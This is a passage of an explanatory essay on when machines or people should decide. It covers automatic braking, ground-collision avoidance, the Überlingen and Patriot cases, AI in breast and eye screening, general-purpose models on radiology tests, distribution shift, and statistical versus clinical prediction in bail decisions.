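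Both groups of cars had drivers, so the study compares a person with a person plus a machine. It does not show that the machine brakes twice as well as the driver. The American Automobile Association (AAA) explains in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) that the pedestrian version applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. The system therefore helps most when the driver is slowest. The study did not test a car that relied on the system for all its braking, and such a car might do much worse than one with an ordinary driver.

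Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and 30% fewer that caused injuries, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Such a system may decide and brake in a fraction of a second, but only once its sensors have detected someone, so speeding up the other steps won't make up for weak detection, the first of the four.

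Pedestrian detection at night seems to be improving. AAA tested four sedans from the 2024 and 2025 model years on a closed course at 25 mph, by day and in the dark, with a robotic pedestrian crossing in front of them. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving* describes the set-up. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that the cars avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of cases, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. Four cars are too few to represent the market. The high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear sometimes helped the systems at night and sometimes made them fail to detect the pedestrian completely. A worker wearing it therefore can't know which cars will miss him, even if human drivers can see him easily.

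A braking system can also brake when there is no danger, which may cause the car behind to hit it. A fair evaluation therefore has to include crashes in which the equipped car was hit from behind, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. Designers can reduce false activations by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but it will then brake later when the danger is real. How long it should wait depends on how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one crash.

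### When the pilot cannot respond at all

A fighter pilot may be unable to react in time even when an alert pilot could. Hard turns can drain enough blood from a pilot's head to knock him out. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds disorientation and mental overload to the reasons pilots fly undamaged F-16s into the ground, and says such crashes are the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't.

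Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes how an automatic recovery system saved a student pilot who had blacked out. The aircraft would have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. That is ten times as long as a surprised driver needs to brake, but most blackouts of this kind last far longer. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, when the aircraft was travelling at 652 knots, or about 1,100 feet a second. A designer who had compared the 15 seconds with the average pilot's reaction time would have decided that the system was unnecessary. The need for it depends on how often pilots take longer to respond than the time available, including when they don't respond at all.

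The evidence for Auto GCAS is a list of rescues. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a later count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Nobody flew a comparison group without the system, and the organisations that publish the counts built it or fly with it. Yet many of the cases are convincing. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020, and it is hard to see what else would have saved them. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes into terrain that account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, which would be almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. A list of rescues can't confirm this because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

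The ground is also unusually easy to identify, since it doesn't move and nobody disguises it. The system works without any action from the pilot, but he keeps some authority because, as Defence Blog notes, he can override it.

### Why reactor operators get half an hour

In a nuclear reactor, sensors continuously measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and the flow of neutrons. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the protection system automatically inserts rods that absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Operators can also trigger the shutdown with a button.

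*Early initiation of safety systems*, the guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for designs that give operators time before they have to act. Safety systems should keep a plant within its safe limits for about 30 minutes after the need for protection first becomes apparent, without needing an operator to start, adjust or switch off anything.

Operators need only a second or two to press a button, but much longer to decide what to do. In the first minutes of an accident, they may face many alarms at once, and different faults can produce the same alarms. As the estimates of human error probability showed, nobody has good data on how often people decide correctly in these conditions. The 30 minutes are best read as a cautious convention about what a designer may assume, not a measurement of how slow operators are. Operators may still act during that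 time, and ONR's guidance also covers what they may do, but the designer can't count on their actions when arguing that the plant is safe.

### Überlingen, where the machine was right

A machine's speed is only part of the reason to give it the final say when it disagrees with a person. This is true even of the mid-air collision over southern Germany that people often cite to show that the faster of the two should decide.

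Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. This instruction, called a resolution advisory, comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to JAA's *Leaflet No. 11* (2005), guidance from Europe's aviation authorities. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. They have enough time to do so, but EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, considers a timely response the most important single factor in how well the system performs.

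On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
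| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's co-pilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeats his own |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

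Both aircraft went down, and all 71 people died.

TCAS had authority over the controller because its instructions were based on better information. Speed can't be the reason, since the controller had spoken seven seconds before TCAS issued its instructions. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft, whereas the controller didn't know that the Boeing was descending, and his radar screen could not have shown it until 20 seconds before the collision.

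The crews might also have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes BFU's conclusion that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS while the other obeyed the controller. The crews needed to know beforehand whether TCAS or the controller had priority, because they could not find out in half a minute. BFU thought that even checking with the controller after an advisory could use up the time left for avoiding a collision.

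The rules in force that night did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Under training guidance from 1997, reproduced in a letter from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pilots should follow TCAS if the two conflicted, but BFU found the regulations as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller told them, and according to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003. Under the version in CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must respond immediately, follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft.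 Pilots have very little time to make that judgement. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

Human decisions were partly responsible for the shortage of time. Work on the radar system that night had disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had allowed for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried to phone him, but couldn't get through. If any of these safeguards had been working, the controller would probably have had time to separate the aircraft himself. BFU notes that with the visual alert, TCAS would not have needed to act.

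### Patriot, where the machine was wrong

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

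According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the US Army, Patriot's software had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado also failed to answer the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because the power supply to its identification equipment had failed without any warning to the crew.

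The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a person needs to react, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and their quick action made the system's misclassification fatal. But if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

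Coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile, which helps explain how a system that worked so well against missiles could do this. Patriot shot down two of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but there were only nine missiles to shoot at, so those two errors made up 18% of its 11 engagements. To reduce that share to 1% with the same numbers of sorties and missiles, Patriot could have shot down only about one sortie in 450,000. The Defense Science Board thought that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and in a war of that kind the same error rate would have mattered far less.

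Both the Defense Science Board and Hawley recommended giving operators more control. This helps only if the operators have information that the software lacks, and in the Tornado's case they had very little. They had no direct data link to their headquarters because part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. An operator who sees only a symbol meaning "missile" has nothing to check it against, so asking him to approve the shot delays it and adds little judgement.

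One crew died because they didn't follow the machine, and the other killed people because they did, but the two machines had different problems to solve. TCAS works with signals from the other aircraft, and a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary climb. Patriot had to infer what an object was from the way it flew, and a mistake meant killing the people in it. There is a good case for giving a machine authority in an emergency if it identifies the situation reliably under the conditions it will meet and if acting on a false alarm does little harm, but speed doesn't make up for failing either condition.

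### The decisions that have no stopwatch

When the time budget is too short for a person to act, people still make the decisions that determine what the machine will do. Somebody chose how certain a braking system must be before it brakes, and somebody set the limits at which a reactor shuts down. The people who make these choices have months, and can test them, argue about them and change them. (Airline crews do something similar on a smaller scale when they settle, before the take-off run, the speed above which they will no longer abort.)

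With Patriot, such decisions included which flight paths to classify as a missile's, which aircraft would fly near the batteries, and whether a battery could fire while cut off from its headquarters. The changes favored by the Tornado inquiry and the Defense Science Board don't require anyone to react faster. The inquiry thought the criteria for identifying missiles should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

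People can also make these decisions badly. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some targets. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and although the army had years to tell crews about it, their training never covered it. So when a missile symbol appeared on their screen, the crew had a minute to decide and no particular reason to doubt the symbol.

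## Perception: detecting and recognising

Patriot and the automatic brakes that missed pedestrians on unlit roads failed at perception, not speed. Perception means detecting that something is there and recognising what it is. Breast screening is a good place to compare people and machines on perception because a few seconds make no difference, the decision is always whether to call the woman back for more tests, and her later medical history usually shows who was right.

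### Skill and threshold

Suppose a radiologist mentally scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) for how suspicious it looks. Mammograms of women with cancer score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap because some cancers are faint and some harmless lumps look alarming. She therefore has to choose a threshold score above which she recalls a woman for further tests. If she lowers the threshold, she will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women.

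Signal detection theory separates her skill from her threshold. Its measure of skill is d-prime (d′), the distance between the average scores of the two groups, counted in standard deviations. Nobody can see her private scores, but if they follow normal curves of equal width, we can work out d′ from her results:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Sensitivity here is the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom she doesn't recall. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.88), or 2.72. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

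The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a reader's sensitivity against the share of healthy women she recalls, at every possible threshold. She moves along her curve when she changes her threshold, and to a higher curve when she becomes more skilled. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random mammogram with cancer scores higher than a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

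A single accuracy figure mixes together a reader's skill, their threshold for recall and how common cancer is. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, our reader makes the right decision for 96.9% of them all. Someone who recalled nobody would be right for 99.4% but would find no cancers.

Sensitivity alone can also mislead. A machine with a sensitivity of 85% and the same specificity of 97% has a d′ of 2.92, so it is better than the reader at telling the two groups apart. If its specificity were 95.4%, its d′ would be 2.72, the same as hers. She could then match its sensitivity by lowering her threshold for recalling women, and the hospital would not need to buy the machine to get the extra sensitivity.

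### What two readers find together

Here is how that reader and the better machine would do on the 10,000 women, separately and together:

| Who decides | Cancers found, of 60 | Healthy women recalled, of 9,940 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 48 | 298 |
| Machine alone | 51 | 298 |
| Recall if either flags the mammogram | 58 | 587 |
| Recall only if both flag it | 41 | 9 |

The last two rows assume that the reader's and the machine's errors are independent. The reader misses 20% of cancers and the machine 15%, so both miss 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, about two women. Recalling every woman flagged by either one finds seven more cancers than using the machine alone, and it recalls about 40 more healthy women for each extra cancer found.

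It is a poor assumption that the reader's and the machine's errors are independent when both examine the same picture. Suppose six of the 60 cancers leave no trace on the mammogram. The reader's 48 and the machine's 51 must then all come from the other 54. Even if their errors on those 54 are independent, the "either" rule finds 54 cancers instead of 58, and the number that both miss rises from two to six. The "both" rule finds 45 instead of 41, because the two agree more often. The reader and the machine may also both mistake a harmless lump for a tumour, so the "either" rule would recall fewer than 587 healthy women and the "both" rule more than 9.

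Cancers like those six are common among interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists could see nothing wrong in 69% of cases. Machines find some of these cancers, but newer software doesn't necessarily find more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that people had already found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

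The effect also appears when a person and a machine read the same mammograms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software on past mammograms from five British screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Of all the cancers found within 39 months, the software flagged 54% and the first human reader 44%. If their errors were independent, together they would have flagged 74%. In a companion study at two London services, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) found that the software and the first reader together flagged only 65% (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). The comparison is rough because the two sets of women differ, but we would expect a nine-point gap if some cancers are hard for both to detect.

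### Three jobs in breast screening

In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram and a panel settles any disagreements. A machine can replace one reader, sort the mammograms by risk, or prompt a reader who may have missed something. Good results in one of these jobs don't show that the machine can do the others.

The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The largest study in routine practice is the German PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

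| | MASAI | PRAIM | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934, assigned at random | 461,818, with radiologists choosing when to use the software | 115,973, from past records |
| The machine's job | Sorted mammograms for one or two readers, and marked suspicious areas | Tagged mammograms that looked normal, and alerted readers who had passed suspicious ones | Read each mammogram by itself |
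| Compared with | Two readers | Two readers | The first reader |
| Cancers | Sensitivity 80.5%, compared with 73.8% | 6.7 found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 | Sensitivity 54.1%, compared with 43.7% |
| False alarms | Specificity 98.5% in both groups | 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 38.3 | Specificity 94.3%, compared with 95.2% |

(The sensitivities in the last column are low mainly because Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers that turned up at the next screening three years later, many of which nobody could have seen the first time.)

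In the MASAI trial, women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 among the other women. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial is convincing evidence that screening with AI was not appreciably less safe, but it leaves open whether AI prevented any interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

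The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Two random groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more. It had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. So, unless chance made the groups unequal, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have harmed anyone. The expert panel takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, but two years of follow-up is too short to show whether it is right.

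MASAI also doesn't show that a machine can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read each one. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

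PRAIM covered more sites and more kinds of equipment, but the radiologists chose whether to open the software for each mammogram, and they used it more often for mammograms that looked normal. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, and recalled noticeably more women with AI. The advantage of 17.6% and the slightly lower recall rate appear only after Eisemann and colleagues adjust for who read each mammogram and how suspicious the software found it. The adjustment makes sense, and they checked it in several ways, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some of those never become dangerous. MASAI also found more cancers with AI support, but its gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers and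 not in those in situ.

PRAIM's most useful figures show what the radiologists and the software each caught. The software showed an alert for 2,233 mammograms that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women in this group turned out to have cancer. The second reader would have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

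Kelly and colleagues come closest to testing the first premise of the argument, since the machine and the person did the same job on the same images. Part of the machine's advantage comes from a lower threshold, because it flagged 5.7% of healthy women and the first reader flagged 4.8%. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the machine and 1.51 for the reader. A reader with that d′ who flagged 5.7% of healthy women would have found about 47% of the cancers. On this rough estimate, the threshold accounts for three of the ten percentage points between their detection rates, and better perception accounts for the other seven. If anything, the comparison was biased against the machine, because doctors could do confirmatory tests when a reader flagged a cancer, whereas a cancer that only the machine flagged counted as a success only if it came to light later. On the other hand, a flag counted as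 a success even if the machine had marked the wrong spot. The machine precisely located 58% of the interval cancers it flagged.

Warren and colleagues then tested what happens when a machine replaces the second reader and human panels settle the disputed cases. Before the panels met, the reader and machine had flagged 32% of the future interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. Afterwards, the figures were 9% and 6%. The panels had removed many false alarms, but they had also overruled the machine on 93 women who did have cancer. Some of these decisions were understandable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the machine had not marked it correctly. But in 24 cases the machine had marked only the cancer, and the panel still dismissed it. Overall sensitivity was almost the same as with two human readers (49.2% and 48.0%), with an estimated 40%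 less reading time. A machine can therefore detect more than a person does without the two together detecting more, which is a problem for the section on whether people and machines do better together.

In November 2026 England launched a larger test, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

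### A machine that screens alone

Eye screening for people with diabetes has gone further in handing decisions to machines. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and photographs of the back of the eye show the damage before the patient notices anything. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that decides, without a clinician reading the photographs, whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it the year before on 900 people in ten American primary care clinics. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, judged against a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images.

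Differences in the task explain why the eye-screening machine works alone and mammography software doesn't. Many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so the machine often screens patients who would otherwise go unexamined, while mammography software would replace a trained reader who is already there. A false alarm from the eye-screening machine sends the patient to an examination that doctors recommend for people with diabetes anyway. Accuracy can't explain why only one machine works alone, since the eye-screening machine's accuracy figures are no better than those of good mammography software. The trial also didn't show that the machine beats an eye specialist, because it didn't have one read the same photographs under the same conditions.

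The condition is also far more common. About a quarter of the people in the trial had it, so at a specificity of 91%, correct referrals outnumbered false ones. At the same specificity, screening our 10,000 women would recall almost 900 who were healthy and find at most 60 cancers.

The software's job is narrow, though. It looks for retinopathy, and a specialist who examined the same eye might notice something else.

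### General-purpose models

The machines described so far were each built for one kind of image. General-purpose AI models, which people use through chatbots, can also interpret X-rays, but they have done worse than radiologists on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five models on 50 deliberately hard cases. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

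That gap has narrowed quickly. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases by November 2025. The test's second version has 200 cases, and according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists' share of correct diagnoses. The models still do worse than the radiologists at signalling when their answers may be wrong. The main score adds points for a confident correct answer, deducts as many for a confident mistake, and gives none for "I don't know". On that score the radiologists got 989 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often.

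Machines can also do badly at tasks that look easy. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 checked X-rays for wrist fractures. It missed 83 of 170 fractures and reported fractures in 59 of 200 images that had none, which gives a d′ of less than 0.6. The researchers gave it only one front view of each wrist and no medical history, and GPT-5 was more than a year old when they published the study. The result is a reason for caution about using GPT-5 in this way, but it is weak evidence about newer models.

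Models trained for one kind of scan can still do better than general-purpose ones. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) introduces Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies, and reports that it outperformed leading general-purpose models at diagnosing and locating abnormalities. But specialised training can make a model less adaptable. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two scans lined up anatomically. The models trained for the task matched or beat the general ones on the kinds of images they had trained on, but did much worse on new kinds.

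### Why machines fail on different images

People miss things because they are tired, hurried or bored, and their attention declines over a long watch. A machine doesn't tire, but its accuracy depends heavily on how closely the images it is given resemble the ones it was trained on. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can come from a new scanner, a new hospital or a different mix of patients, and a person may not even notice it.

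The performance of mammography software varies widely between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUC at about 0.89, but estimates that in a new setting it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. A hospital therefore can't assume that the software will match the published average there.

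Machines sometimes do well by relying on the wrong cues, which researchers call shortcuts. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American sources. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those sources but 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system. Pneumonia was far more common in one training source than in the other, and a network could tell almost perfectly which source an X-ray came from. The pneumonia network could therefore raise its score by recognising the hospital from cues a radiologist wouldn't use for diagnosis, such as the style of the label in the corner. Recognising the hospital didn't help with X-rays from elsewhere.

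Models that combine images with text have another shortcut, as the title of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) suggests. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without using the image, perhaps because one answer is usually right, a good score on that question isn't evidence that it can interpret the image. Evaluators can check for this by removing the image and asking the question again.

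Blur, glare and electronic noise affect people and machines differently. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of image noise could beat people on that kind, yet did very badly on another, even when the two looked much alike to people. Clinics produce plenty of poor images. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported that Google's retinopathy software, when tried in Thailand, rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but those patients still needed someone to examine them.

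Most of these machines learn from large numbers of examples, so they have trouble with rare objects. A condition that affects one patient in 100,000 will appear about ten times in a million scans, while a radiologist may recognise it from a single picture in a textbook. The cars that lost sight of a pedestrian in high-visibility clothing may have had a similar problem, since few pedestrians wear it.

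Distribution shift can also make a machine's threshold wrong without reducing its skill. Kelly and colleagues chose the threshold for Google's software using mammograms from around 2016, and in 2023 they ran the software at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% in the historical data. The first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The software's AUC was 0.98 in both periods, so it was separating cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, but its scores had drifted upwards and the old threshold now flagged too many healthy women. Newer equipment is one possible cause, because in the historical data the software had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

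After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could act quickly because an excess of recalls shows up within days. A drop in sensitivity would have been much harder to spot. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the whole trial run, and the cancers that everybody missed would take up to three years to appear.

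## Cognition: prediction, diagnosis and longer reasoning

Parole boards, doctors and investors often have to predict what will happen from a few facts that don't all support the same conclusion, whereas a radiologist judges what an image shows now. Psychologists began comparing people with formulas at such predictions long before computers could read mammograms, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

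### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of turning facts into a forecast. Grove and Meehl later defined both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person considers the facts informally, perhaps talking to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the conclusion. "Clinical" describes the method, so a judge can predict clinically too. By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts.

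*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared predictions made by clinicians with those made by formulas in 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, with a small effect size of 0.12. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

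The studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula weren't concentrated in any one field. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. But more information didn't reliably help. In the 2000 analysis, clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had interview data.

A fixed rule does well largely because it gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas a person's weights vary from case to case. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated this effect using 29 clinicians who had diagnosed the same psychiatric patients from their personality-test scores. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. Although each formula was based only on those judgements, most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they modelled, because they left out the inconsistency.

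An equation from the study of judgement, known as the lens model, shows what a person would need in order to make up the difference:

accuracy = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the person's forecasts and what happens. R is the same correlation for the best simple rule. S is how consistently the person follows a rule of their own, and G is how closely that rule resembles the best one. C measures whether the person's departures from their own rule correlate with the best rule's errors.

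Suppose R is 0.6, S is 0.8 and G is 0.9. If the person's departures are pure noise, C is zero and accuracy is 0.43. Applying the person's own rule without the noise would raise accuracy to 0.54, and the best rule would reach 0.60. For the person to match the best rule, the departures would have to be fairly well informed, with a C of 0.35.

### Broken legs

People are sometimes right to overrule a rule that is usually more accurate than they are. In Meehl's example, a rule uses a professor's habits to predict, with high accuracy, that he will go to the cinema on a certain evening. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records used to build it. A broken-leg case is one where a person can see a rare, decisive fact that the rule ignores.

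But people often mistake ordinary cases for broken legs. When the prediction is a plain yes or no, overriding the rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Suppose a rule is right on 900 evenings out of 1,000, and five of its errors involve real broken legs. Someone who overrides it on exactly those five evenings raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. Someone who also overrides it on 45 ordinary evenings, because the professor looked tired, corrects about four more errors but spoils about 41 good predictions, so accuracy falls to 87%, three points below the rule alone.

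What counts as a broken-leg case also depends on what information the machine can use. A formula with ten inputs can't use a sentence in a nurse's notes, but a language model can, so it should miss the broken leg only if nobody wrote it down.

### Outcomes that courts never observe

Bail is a good place to look for "broken legs", unusual facts that a person can take into account but a statistical model misses, because American judges make millions of bail decisions a year and each one depends on a prediction. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based on whether he seems likely to miss his court date or commit a crime.

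It is hard to tell whether a machine would make better bail decisions than a judge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that researchers see outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Suppose a judge jails a young man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. A machine that uses only the record would release him. A researcher can't observe what he would have done, and might estimate it from young men with clean records who were released. But judges released those men partly because they hadn't threatened anybody. The estimate would therefore make the machine's choice look safe and the judge's look needlessly harsh, because the data don't include the threat.

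Kleinberg and colleagues got round this in New York, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are much stricter than others. Imagine a lenient judge who releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 go on to miss court, and a strict one who releases 80, of whom 12 do. The machine starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it considers riskiest. If six of those ten were among the 15, it is left with 80 released defendants and nine missed dates, against the strict judge's 12. The researchers never have to guess, because the machine only jails people whose outcomes they already know. (It does inherit the lenient judge's decisions about the other ten, so this isn't a test of a machine working from scratch.)

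The machine chose better than the strict judges did. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the machine could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they also depend on estimated outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

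In an experiment published the same year, Dressel and Farid gave 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions each of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and a commercial algorithm called COMPAS did little better, at 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that when Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, they got much the same result, but the algorithms' lead grew when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Judges don't get that feedback promptly, if at all, and they never get it for the people they jail.

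### Judges who override

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a machine with judges working without it. In practice the judge usually sees the machine's advice and makes the final decision, so it is more useful to ask whether judges' overrides improve on the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk score for years.

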